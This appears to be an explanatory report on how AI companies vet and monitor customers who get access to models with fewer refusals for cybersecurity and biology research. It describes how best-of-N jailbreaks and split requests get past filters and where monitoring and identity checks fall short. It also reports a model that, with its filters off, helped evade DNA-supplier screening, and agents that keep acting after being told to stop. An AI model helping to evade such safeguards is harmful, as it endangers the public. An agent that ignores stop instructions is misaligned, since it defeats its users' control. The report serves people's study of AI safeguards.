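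To test interbank transfer systems, the team needs Specialized Access. It must show that it has authority to test that type of system and list the tasks it can't complete with Red Team Access. The bank also attests that it uses single sign-on (one company-managed login for all its services) and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier in depth with the US government and sets no target time. Its published rules don't include the agencies' names or criteria. A government might contribute information that a company can't easily get, such as intelligence about an applicant's foreign ties. Anthropic says organisations that had joined Project Glasswing move into the tier without a new approval for current models. It is working with the government to admit more organisations in the US and abroad.

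Businesses apply for Daybreak from inside OpenAI's products. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator must submit it, and one approval covers both the API and ChatGPT. Persona then contacts the business to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the company equivalent of KYC. After that, OpenAI runs its own eligibility and suitability checks and tells the business whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both.

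A bank with Red approval can use GPT-5.6-Cyber but must apply separately for GPT-6 Cyber. By default, it must also give OpenAI the network addresses from which it will call GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI publishes no review times for these decisions and states that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access.

### What applicants sign

Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber terms, organisations that apply also warrant that their answers on the application form are "true and correct in all respects" and promise to report any material change. A false or misleading answer is a material breach of contract. An organisation may give access only to its own staff who need it, and may not share or sell that access without OpenAI's written consent.

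The terms also include a Cyber Abuse Policy, which bans conduct such as unauthorised access, credential theft, malware, evading detection and helping sanctioned organisations. It exempts authorised security testing if the work doesn't enable real-world harm, target live systems without permission or give practical help to abusers. Penetration testers normally use many of the banned techniques, so whether a customer has broken the policy often depends on whether the system's owner agreed to the test.

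The person who submits the form attests that the answers are accurate and complete, that they have authority to sign and the necessary internal approvals, that they will tell OpenAI in writing if an answer stops being true, and that the customer accepts the terms. They vouch for the answers only to the best of their knowledge, after proper inquiry and with reasonable care. The organisation's own warranty has no such qualification, so an honest mistake could still put the organisation in breach.

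The costliest promise is an indemnity. If anyone uses the customer's approved credentials in a way that breaks the terms, the customer must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. A bank therefore has a strong reason to watch its testers, since one employee's attack on a stranger's network could be very expensive, but a company with no assets risks almost nothing by signing. Government bodies that can't legally agree to the indemnity are exempt, but the programme's version for government work forbids offensive operations.

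Applicants to Anthropic's programme accept its terms in the company's online portal, and firms that offer managed services also sign a partner agreement. Serving customers without approval breaks the terms and is a reason for removal. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### What each proof establishes

The proofs help show whether the applicant exists, is competent, has authority to test a given system, and means well. The table sorts the proofs by the question each mainly helps answer and by how far an outside source can confirm it.

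| Proof | What it mainly establishes | Who or what can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID and live selfie | The person exists and is the one applying | A check of the document and a comparison of faces |
| Legal name, address, registration number | The organisation exists | A public company register |
| CVE credit, FIRST membership, accreditation | The firm is competent | A public listing |
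| Staff certifications | The testers are competent | The issuer's directory or web page |
| ISO certificate or SOC 2 report | The organisation manages its security | The auditor |
| Redacted test report | The team has done such work | Little beyond the document itself |
| Client reference | The firm has done such work with permission | The client |
| Sector registry listing | The organisation runs a type of critical system | The registry |
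| Confirmation that each test has prior approval | Authority to test | The applicant's word |
| Background checks on staff | The staff are trustworthy | The applicant's word |
| Description of intended use, signed terms | Good intentions | The applicant's word |

Outside sources are most useful for the first two questions. Anthropic prefers public registries, certification directories and issuers' own pages to uploaded files, and asks that the name on each piece of evidence match the applicant's. A genuine certificate in someone else's name proves nothing about the applicant. Registry lookups don't fully solve the separate problem of forged and borrowed proof.

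A redacted report can show that a team knows how to run a test and write it up, and it implies that a client gave permission. But the redaction removes the details a reviewer would need to confirm this with the client. Anthropic lets small testing firms submit a client reference instead of a report, which gives the reviewer someone to contact.

An applicant's authority to test is the claim with the least outside evidence behind it. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic has an administrator run a command in the cloud account to prove control of it. Applicants don't have to pass a similar check for the systems they intend to attack. An in-house team could sometimes do so, since website owners often prove that they control a site by placing a code on it. That wouldn't work for a testing firm, whose clients own the targets, or for a bug hunter,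 whose permission comes from a company's published rules. Those rules are public, but Anthropic approves the hunter once, not for each target.

Specialized Access goes somewhat further because the applicant must show authority over the type of system it tests. But that evidence covers a category, such as power grids, and the customer must still get permission for each new test.

The security controls test whether the applicant can keep others from using its access more than they test the applicant's honesty. For most of them, Anthropic relies on what the applicant attests when it applies. Anthropic can enforce some of them later through account settings, but it can't see whether a firm ran background checks.

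### Why good intentions have to be inferred

No document proves that someone means well, so companies infer it from the applicant's other evidence. That evidence helps only to the extent that it is harder for an attacker to supply than for an honest professional. Certificates of skill are therefore weak evidence of good intent, because a skilled attacker can pass the same exam. They mainly keep out unskilled people and show that an applicant's work matches the stated purpose. For example, a request for exploit-building tools would stand out more from a dental clinic than from a security testing firm.

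Identity checks are more informative about intent because they take away attackers' anonymity. Most criminals would rather not link their passport to an account whose requests the provider records. A long public record is further evidence of intent, since it takes years to build and the holder would lose it if caught. Van de Meer's blog was evidence of this kind, though it contained no formal proof of skill or permission.

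Signed promises depend on the identity check, because an attacker can sign anything and the penalties matter only if OpenAI or Anthropic can find the signer and the signer has something to lose. A false declaration still gives the company clear grounds to close the account or sue. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, acknowledges that the extra information it collects is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and OpenAI also relies on other safeguards.

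Some of the criteria are unrelated to the applicant's honesty. OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, so a maintainer of popular software may have a better case than an equally honest hobbyist. Anthropic considers the laws an organisation operates under, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers may put the capabilities to other uses. A testing firm with excellent credentials and honest intentions could therefore be refused because of where it operates or who its clients are.

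## What controls remain after a customer is admitted?

Approved customers must protect their accounts, keep access within the approved team and work under whatever filters their tier leaves in place. Anthropic also requires most CVP customers to let it keep records of their use, while OpenAI handles record-keeping separately from Daybreak approval. The entry checks happen only once, and a customer who passed them may later hire someone dishonest or lose control of an account.

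### Tying an account to its holder

Individual Daybreak users must own a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. When a user registers the key with OpenAI, the key creates two linked numbers, a public one that OpenAI stores and a private one that stays inside the key. At each sign-in, the key uses the private number to sign a fresh random message from OpenAI, which checks the signature with the public number. The signature also covers the address of the website requesting it, so a fake login page can't pass it on to the real site. *OpenAI Adds Smartphone Passkeys and Custom YubiKeys for ChatGPT Account Protection*, by Mobile ID World, adds that a fake page can't trick the key into releasing the private number. Passwords and texted codes are easier to steal because the victim can type them into the wrong page.

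Many people keep their passkeys, a type of sign-in credential, on a phone or in a password manager that copies them between devices. People who share a password manager can therefore share an account. To prevent this, OpenAI requires at least one passkey that the user can't copy, sync or back up. The device that holds it must send signed information about its model during registration, which makes it hard to pass off software as hardware. A user can still lend the device to someone else, but can't use it in the meantime.

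The rule works better against phishing than against members lending their accounts. The second sign-in method can be another eligible passkey instead of a second physical key, and a member might be able to share that passkey. Members can also sign in themselves and then let someone else use the computer.

OpenAI introduced these requirements in stages. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, required individuals using its most permissive cybersecurity models to switch on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords, by 1 June. A passkey on a phone was still enough. In July Biometric Update reported that a hardware-backed passkey would be compulsory from 1 September, and in August OpenAI gave the same date. The key maker Yubico, which sells a bundle of keys with OpenAI, described the requirement as live on that day. However, in November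 OpenAI's help page gave existing individual users until 1 October. OpenAI may have applied the rule to new members first and given existing ones another month.

Advanced Account Security also turns off account recovery by email and text message, shortens sign-in sessions and alerts the user to each login. Shorter sessions give an intruder less time on a computer whose owner has already signed in, an attack that security keys don't prevent. In April OpenAI let organisations attest instead that their single sign-on resists phishing, so a bank's testers may not need the security keys that an independent bug hunter has to buy.

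### Credentials for software

Programs that call a model through the API can't tap a security key, so they usually identify themselves with an API key, which is a long string of characters. Anyone who copies the API key can use it until it expires or its owner cancels it. Developers sometimes leave these keys in source code by accident.

Anthropic enforces the seven-day limit on API keys through Defense Access workspace settings. These workspaces will stop accepting API keys on 15 December. Workspaces with Red Team or Specialized Access must already have API keys turned off. Anthropic recommends that customers move to Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a temporary credential. A thief would then usually have to break into the customer's systems, because a copied credential soon stops working.

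For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires the customer's outbound network address to be on an approved list, so a stolen key should fail when used from another network. The check doesn't stop an intruder already inside the customer's network, or an employee who relays a friend's requests through an office computer.

### Who inside the organisation gets access

Most employees of an approved company don't need an unlocked model. Anthropic's API customers assign their tier to a workspace, which has its own members and settings. They can't use the default workspace, so an administrator has to choose who gets access. Enterprise customers assign the tier to a custom role. Team plans have no such divisions, and Defense Access applies to every user.

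OpenAI uses separate projects and roles to control access to Daybreak, which is off by default, but its two levels, Blue and Red, are less clearly separated. As of 30 November 2026, an employee with only Daybreak Blue enabled could get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra if the employer had Red approval. If the employer had only Blue approval, the same employee would get Astra's standard safeguards. An administrator at a company with Red approval who assigns Blue to keep a developer on defensive work may therefore give that developer more access than intended.

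Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 approved users and Specialized Access at 25, and sets no default limit for Defense Access. Every administrator of the organisation counts towards the cap, presumably because administrators can give themselves access. A bank with 70 testers and eight administrators would be three over the Red Team limit, and all its workspaces would lose CVP access until it removed three people.

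Within the cap, administrators can add people without a new application, as long as the new users belong to the team named in the original application and meet the tier's security requirements. Anthropic asks for ID only from the person who applies, so it depends on the customer to enforce these conditions. If the customer doesn't enforce them, the cap limits the damage. A dishonest company could still give access to dozens of outsiders, but it couldn't openly sell accounts to thousands.

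Upper-tier teams must work on devices that the organisation controls, so the organisation can update a tester's laptop, check it for signs of a break-in and lock it when the tester leaves. Employees' own computers are much harder to supervise.

### Limits on the work itself

The filters that remain depend on the model as well as the tier. As of late November, Daybreak Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but left the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, where reduced refusals require Red. Most approved defenders therefore face looser safeguards only on slightly older models. OpenAI's filters can still block an approved customer's request, slow it down or send it to another model before any answer appears.

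In August OpenAI also began urging Daybreak customers to use auto-review in Codex, its coding agent. Auto-review checks actions that need elevated permissions before the agent carries them out, and can block those likely to cause serious damage. It is most useful against an agent's mistakes, because a customer who wants to attack someone can leave it off.

Neither company lets customers pass on their access, because the recipients would not have been checked. Anthropic's separate approval for client work covers only one service or product at a time, and data retention must stay on for security products that outside customers use.

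Companies that also sell ordinary AI products have to keep customer traffic separate from their CVP work. On the API, they can put customer traffic in a workspace without CVP. A company on a Team plan can't separate the two and must not serve customers from that account until Anthropic approves the service.

OpenAI's ban on sharing or selling access also covers embedding Daybreak in a product and relaying other people's requests to it. The exception is its partner programme, whose members include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. A partner's clients don't automatically get direct access, according to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. Under OpenAI's contract, the customer is responsible for everything done with its approved credentials and must report suspected misuse immediately.

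### What monitoring needs to see

Monitoring has to catch attacks that repeat one request many times, as well as those split into harmless-looking pieces. A filter that checks each message separately cannot detect the repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. As an illustration, if each variation had a 0.5% chance of passing the filter and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would be 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%.

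A provider could detect that attack without storing any text, by counting the blocked requests from each account. Counting doesn't work against an attack split across several requests, because the filter never blocks the pieces. An attacker can also spread the pieces over several accounts. The provider's software has to compare the requests to connect the pieces, so someone must have kept the requests.

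Records also help detect stolen credentials, since a thief's requests may differ from the account's usual work. They can also show when an agent is going wrong. For example, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions a system that continues to act after its user has told it to stop, which is hard to recognise from one request.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days, even for business customers who had zero data retention (ZDR). By default, none of its staff can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after software flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires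 it to keep them.

### Why some customers refuse

Many businesses were unwilling or unable to accept Anthropic's data retention requirement. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because of the data they would have had to hand over, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Some must follow strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would be an outsider. A company that lets another vendor store its data may also have to notify its own customers and change their contracts.

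Security teams have another reason to be cautious, because the record of a penetration test can list weaknesses that the owner hasn't fixed yet. That list would be very useful to anyone who broke into the provider's storage.

OpenAI previewed its answer, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic responded on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. Until it was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

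| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | On infrastructure the customer controls, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers in a version still under development in August | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses |
| What searches them | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
| Who receives alerts | The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets its category and severity | The customer |
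| What the provider's staff can read | Only what the customer chooses to share, apart from images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Anthropic doesn't require its own staff to review anything |
| Availability | Required by November for GPT-6 Cyber projects that use ZDR | In phases from autumn 2026, for eligible customers |

Both systems move the records to the customer, but the provider's software still searches them. The Stack pointed out that Anthropic's customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Customers who want no records at all, even on their own servers, therefore can't have that. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR, so a bug hunter on one of those plans can't use it to keep records from OpenAI.

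The two arrangements differ most when the customer is the attacker. A bank is the right party to alert when a thief is using its credentials, but if a criminal runs the approved company, an alert sent only to the company warns the criminal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes flags going directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic. The system therefore suits large, well-known companies better than obscure firms that have just passed an identity check.

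OpenAI receives a signal and can use it to decide whether to act against the account. But the signal's category and severity reveal little about a penetration tester, because approved tests look very much like attacks. To tell them apart, a reviewer would want to know which system the tester attacked and whether its owner agreed, and OpenAI's staff can't read that part of the record. The customer can choose to share it, for instance to appeal a decision. A criminal would presumably refuse, but an honest bank that has promised its clients confidentiality might refuse too.

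Under Anthropic's CVP rules, organisations exempt from its retention policy can use the programme with zero data retention for their own security work, while everyone else must accept data retention.

### The problem on Amazon Bedrock

CVP requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several developers, doesn't yet support such review. Under the October rules, Anthropic therefore offers CVP on Bedrock only to organisations that it has exempted from data retention. A Bedrock customer without that exemption can't join, even if it is willing to let Anthropic review its records.

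Anthropic plans to admit more Bedrock customers through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's reviewers. CVP customers on Google Cloud's Agent Platform have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. OpenAI already offers both Daybreak levels on Bedrock, but customers still need OpenAI's approval.

### How access ends

OpenAI, like Anthropic, can withdraw access at its discretion. Its terms let it suspend or end access without a refund, or ask for more documents before the customer can continue, whenever it thinks this is necessary to protect its services or business. A customer who loses access still has any exploits they have already saved.

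Individuals can lose access to Daybreak without misusing it. OpenAI may withdraw approval from members who switch off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying hardware key on their account. They keep their ChatGPT account and chats but return to standard model access. To regain Daybreak, they must fix the settings, repeat the identity check and pass another review. OpenAI doesn't explain the repeat check, but someone else could have taken over the account while its protection was off.

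A member who loses a key can sign in with a spare if they have registered one. Otherwise, they can use a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours. Starting this process doesn't by itself end Daybreak access. A member who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't reset it.

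## How do the tiers for life scientists differ?

A security researcher who works alone can apply for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access, but OpenAI's biology programmes accept only organisations and, at US universities, laboratories. Each applicant must show that it supervises its scientists and must continue to monitor how they use the model. OpenAI has one programme for biological work on its general models and another for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models trained for life-science research. Undated rules below were in force in early December 2026.

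### Why biologists need a tier

Biology raises the same dual-use problem as security. A vaccine developer has to understand how a virus gets into human cells, and so does anyone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three models in that family as High capability in biological and chemical risk under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating dangerous abilities. Even the cheapest model therefore comes with safeguards for biology.

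SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, measures how well such safeguards work with a benchmark of 542 prompts written by PhD-level experts. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) divides the prompts into three groups. SecureBio thinks developers should restrict a narrow set of the highest-risk topics, let verified researchers reach potentially risky ones, and leave benign biology open to everyone. A biology tier can provide the middle level of access. Filters also stop harmless work. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign prompts in October 2026, which rose to about 57% in early November.

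A filter might block a great deal of what the models can answer. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61% on difficult virology questions with its biological filters off, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures the model's knowledge and overstates the help an ordinary user gets.

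### Biology on the general models

Organisations apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to use OpenAI's general models for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to act for the organisation. The research must also fit the institution's mission. A children's hospital would easily meet this requirement for research on inherited disease, but it would have to explain why it wanted help studying how flu spreads between wild birds.

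The permitted work is broad, including vaccine development, genomics, public health, regulatory paperwork and supervised teaching. However, each customer may do only the activities described in its approved application, whereas Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers each permit a standard list of work.

Applicants also tick boxes to confirm that they have ways to report misconduct, basic controls against dishonest insiders, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access or misuse. The warranty and indemnity match those in the cybersecurity terms. OpenAI initially relies on applicants' own statements about their internal controls, but it can ask for documents before or after approval.

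OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is a similar program for selected institutions that already have a service agreement. They apply through their account representative, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls along with the intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block anything associated with weapons or other acute risks.

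### GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind is the more specialised option. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented it on 16 April as a model for early drug discovery, where scientists must combine published papers, databases and their own experiments. It beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills. The largest gain was in designing the DNA and enzymes for cloning experiments.

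OpenAI also tested the model with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on unpublished RNA sequences that the model could not have seen in training. Compared with 57 earlier scores from human experts, the best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting how a sequence would function and around the 84th at writing new sequences. A scientist who cannot tell which of ten answers is best would get less out of the model than these figures suggest.

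As of November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, Discovery and Research. The table compares them with the general-model programmes and the plan for academic laboratories.

| Route | Who can apply | What it gives | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a biology research purpose | Biological work on general models | Only the activities in the approved application |
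| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | Fuller answers on dual-use topics | Weapons-related answers stay blocked |
| Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements | Rosalind 5.5 for everyday research, such as analysing data and planning experiments | Stricter monitoring than Research |
| Rosalind Research | The same organisations, after a further review | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited group, GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Internal use only |
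| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind | No API access |

The lower Rosalind tier has the stricter monitoring, perhaps because OpenAI has examined Research customers more closely and so trusts them more. Frontier work on pathogens or toxins would also frequently set off a sensitive monitor.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) lists trust-based access among the model's safeguards, alongside the model's own behaviour and system-level protections. Its biological evaluations cover virology troubleshooting, laboratory protocols and a screen of how coronaviruses, including the one that causes COVID-19, enter cells through the ACE2 protein. Skill at such tasks helps people design vaccines and antiviral drugs but also worries biosecurity specialists, so a more useful Rosalind model is likely to be more dangerous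 if OpenAI loses control of it.

OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, but anyone can use its life-science plugin, which connects OpenAI's general models to more than 50 public databases and tools. Approved organisations may not put GPT-Rosalind into products for their own customers, and OpenAI does not currently offer the model's API for external commercial use. In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic both have routes for firms that serve clients.

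### How access widened

GPT-Rosalind began as a research preview for Enterprise customers in the United States. Early users included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna and the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit. On 29 May, OpenAI extended access to selected US government and allied partners working on public health, and launched Rosalind Biodefense for developers who build tools against pandemics and biological attacks. OpenAI invited applications to that programme from academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated teams and from small and medium-sized companies.

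In June, OpenAI opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide. The 11 September announcement, sometimes mistaken for the global opening, ended the preview and set 5 October as the date customers would start paying published prices.

On 15 October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access as a separate route for academic laboratories. The head of the laboratory or a designated lead applies, and approval covers only that laboratory, not everyone with the same university email domain. If the university already has an Enterprise agreement, the laboratory has to go through the university. The plan covers only US universities, so a laboratory in Kenya or Britain would need an institutional agreement.

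### The three tests

OpenAI has judged applicants for GPT-Rosalind by three tests since the launch. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from the preview, sets them out.

- **Beneficial use.** The organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, such as improving public health or strengthening biodefence.
- **Governance.** It must have a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and one person who answers for safety.
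- **Controlled access.** It must give the model only to people with an approved need, withdraw access promptly when the need ends, and protect its systems against intruders.

None of these tests assesses scientific skill, whereas Anthropic wants proof of skill from offensive security teams. A biologist's employer has usually already judged their competence.

The test of beneficial use goes further than its nearest equivalent in cybersecurity. OpenAI requires biology applicants to argue that their work benefits the public, and Anthropic's published criteria for penetration-testing firms include no such requirement. "Clear public benefit" is a loose standard, though, and a company developing a profitable drug for a mild complaint could claim to meet it.

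The governance test matters most for people already inside the organisation. During the preview, the person who submitted the form showed a government ID and supplied basic business information. This verified the applicant but not the chemists who might use the model afterwards, so OpenAI depends on the employer to know them.

Any verified member with authority to represent the organisation can now apply for access, but a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms and authorise activation. An administrator must then turn the model on for each approved group. In Enterprise workspaces, GPT-6 Rosalind Research is off for the first two weeks, even for organisations that already had Research approval. A user who holds two roles keeps access if either role allows it, so an administrator who switches the model off in only one role may leave that user with access by mistake.

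### Why institutions do the vouching

Life-science institutions already check people and projects for reasons unrelated to AI. US rules have long required universities that take federal health-research money for genetic engineering to have a biosafety committee review the experiments. Anyone who handles the most dangerous listed pathogens must pass an FBI check. Funders read proposals and expect reports afterwards. Independent bug hunters have no such oversight, and a company that publishes rules for them may know nothing about a particular hunter until that person's first report arrives.

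Life scientists also differ from penetration testers in who authorises their work. A penetration tester needs the consent of whoever owns the target, which OpenAI can rarely check. A biologist's permission comes largely from the employer and its regulators, so the organisation that signs OpenAI's terms can confirm most of it. However, biosafety committees mainly review work with physical samples, so they may never review a scientist who only asks a model to design a sequence.

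The need for a laboratory is another reason. A working exploit is already a weapon that anyone can copy, whereas a biological design becomes dangerous only when someone makes it, which takes equipment, materials and practice. An impostor who gained access to GPT-Rosalind would still need most of these, and other people might notice the attempt. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, though not necessarily well.

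Vetting applicants by institution selects people who already have access to a laboratory. A dishonest employee of an approved institute would have the model, the equipment and a legitimate reason to be in the lab at odd hours. For OpenAI's biology tiers, insiders are probably a greater danger than outsiders with forged credentials, which would explain why its terms cover misconduct reporting and insider risk at length.

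Harm may also appear slowly and be hard to trace. A company may detect a network intrusion within hours, but an outbreak can take weeks to notice, and a deliberate release may look like a natural one. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to US politicians and news organisations, and five people died. Only in 2008 did the FBI announce its conclusion, blaming a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory who had died before any trial.

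Records that a provider deletes after 30 days will be of little help to an investigation that takes seven years, so a monitor for biology has to detect misuse while the user is still asking questions. The anthrax case also shows the weakness of relying on institutions, since a government biodefence laboratory is the kind of applicant that would pass all three tests.

This approach leaves independent biologists with no obvious way to get access at OpenAI, even when their work is harmless. The closest thing to an individual application is the Academic Plan, which requires the applicant to lead a university laboratory.

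### What the model itself still refuses

Once a developer lifts a model's filters for approved biologists, safety depends on the refusals the model learned in training. In October, SecureBio found that these refusals can easily disappear. With its biological filters off, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of SecureBio's requests for help in getting past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them.

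In some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued to help. That reduces the immediate risk, but SecureBio noted that the same method might work on a harmful sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout.

SecureBio pointed out that a developer can disable classifiers for trusted-access customers. A customer with that arrangement would have had a model with almost no resistance to this kind of request. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol still completed almost none of the advanced requests without its filters in OpenAI's August cybersecurity test. The effect of removing a filter therefore has to be measured for each model and each field.

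### Anthropic's biology access and specialised design tools

Anthropic has taken the general-model approach. Its biology access would lift the biology and chemistry filters on Fable 5, giving approved researchers the biological abilities of a Mythos model under the Fable name. Anthropic does not need a separate science model for this, and the main risk comes from the abilities the filters had blocked.

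Biological design tools, which are specialised models that predict the shape of proteins or write new genetic sequences, are harder to control because scientists often run them on their own computers. In November 2024, Google DeepMind published the code of AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but gave the trained model only to academics who asked for it and agreed not to use it commercially. Those conditions protect Google's interests in drug discovery at least as much as public safety. In 2025, the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, let anyone download Evo 2, a model of DNA, but left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data.

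Developers can keep control of a tool by hosting it themselves, but general AI agents are making that less effective. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone. A version without biological safeguards, which OpenAI has not released, scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks and sometimes beat the published results. Restricting a tool while publishing a full account of how it works may therefore keep it only from people without a capable agent. The filters and tiers on general models then help protect specialised tools too.

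### Approval in one field does not carry over

Approval for either biology or cybersecurity does not loosen safeguards in the other field. Anthropic's rules keep the two approvals separate, and OpenAI handles applications for Daybreak separately from those for its biology programmes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model receives the same safety training as GPT-5.5 outside biology, so a Rosalind user who asks for an exploit should get the same trained refusals as anyone else.

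A drug company that wants help with both life science and cybersecurity must therefore apply twice. Its chemists could have Research access while its security team still gets refusals when it tests the laboratory's network. A specialist who checks whether criminals could fool a DNA supplier's screening software would presumably need both approvals, because the work requires understanding the software's flaws as well as the dangerous sequences. Even then the model may refuse, since SecureBio's test counts help with evading that screening as a hazard in itself.

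## How do risk assessments credit identity verification?

OpenAI counts identity verification among the safeguards that make its strongest models safe enough to release, but neither its main safety policy nor its safety report on GPT-6 Astra estimates how much risk verification removes. That estimate requires working out what would happen without verification, and it depends heavily on whether the alternative is a tier open to anyone who asks or no tier at all.

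### The standard for releasing a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. It applies only to severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. If a criminal used an unlocked model to shut down one hospital's computers, the harm would fall below that threshold, although OpenAI's other safeguards address smaller harms.

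OpenAI rates a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, it rates a model High if the model removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It rates a model Critical if the model can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

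Limiting who can use a model can't lower these ratings, because OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Trusted access matters at the next stage, when staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could happen, match each to safeguards, describe how well the safeguards work and assess the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

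OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimize". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 revision, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. A numerical limit would be hard to apply, because attacks on this scale are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency. But without one, two reviewers could both follow the policy and still reach opposite decisions from the same evidence about an ID check.

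The framework allows OpenAI to use one or more of three kinds of argument that users won't cause severe harm through a given route. For each kind, it gives examples of safeguards that could support the argument and possible ways to test them.

| Argument | Examples of safeguards | Suggested tests |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: users can't get the dangerous help | Training the model to refuse and to resist jailbreaks | Red-team success for a given effort, jailbreaks found in use, public bounties and benchmarks |
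| Usage monitoring: the company stops misuse before it does too much harm | Classifiers, human review, account bans | Detection accuracy, speed of response, time to fix a jailbreak, red-teamers' success at opening accounts undetected |
| Trust-based access: the people admitted won't cause severe harm | KYC, identity verification, trusted customer relationships, different limits for different customers | Widening access in stages while watching for abuse |

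Identity verification supports the argument that is tested least rigorously, because widening access in stages reveals only the abuse that monitoring detects. Suppose a company admits 300 customers and finds no attackers. If its monitoring would catch every attacker, the company can be about 95% confident that attackers make up less than 1% of the kind of customer it admits. If monitoring catches only 60% of attackers, that limit rises to about 1.7%, or up to 170 attackers among 10,000 customers.

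OpenAI lists a better test under monitoring, in which red-teamers try to open accounts without detection and the company records how many they open with a given budget. The same test would work for a trusted-access tier, with testers trying to get an impostor approved. OpenAI describes all these tests as examples, so it may well use others.

### Trusted access in the system cards

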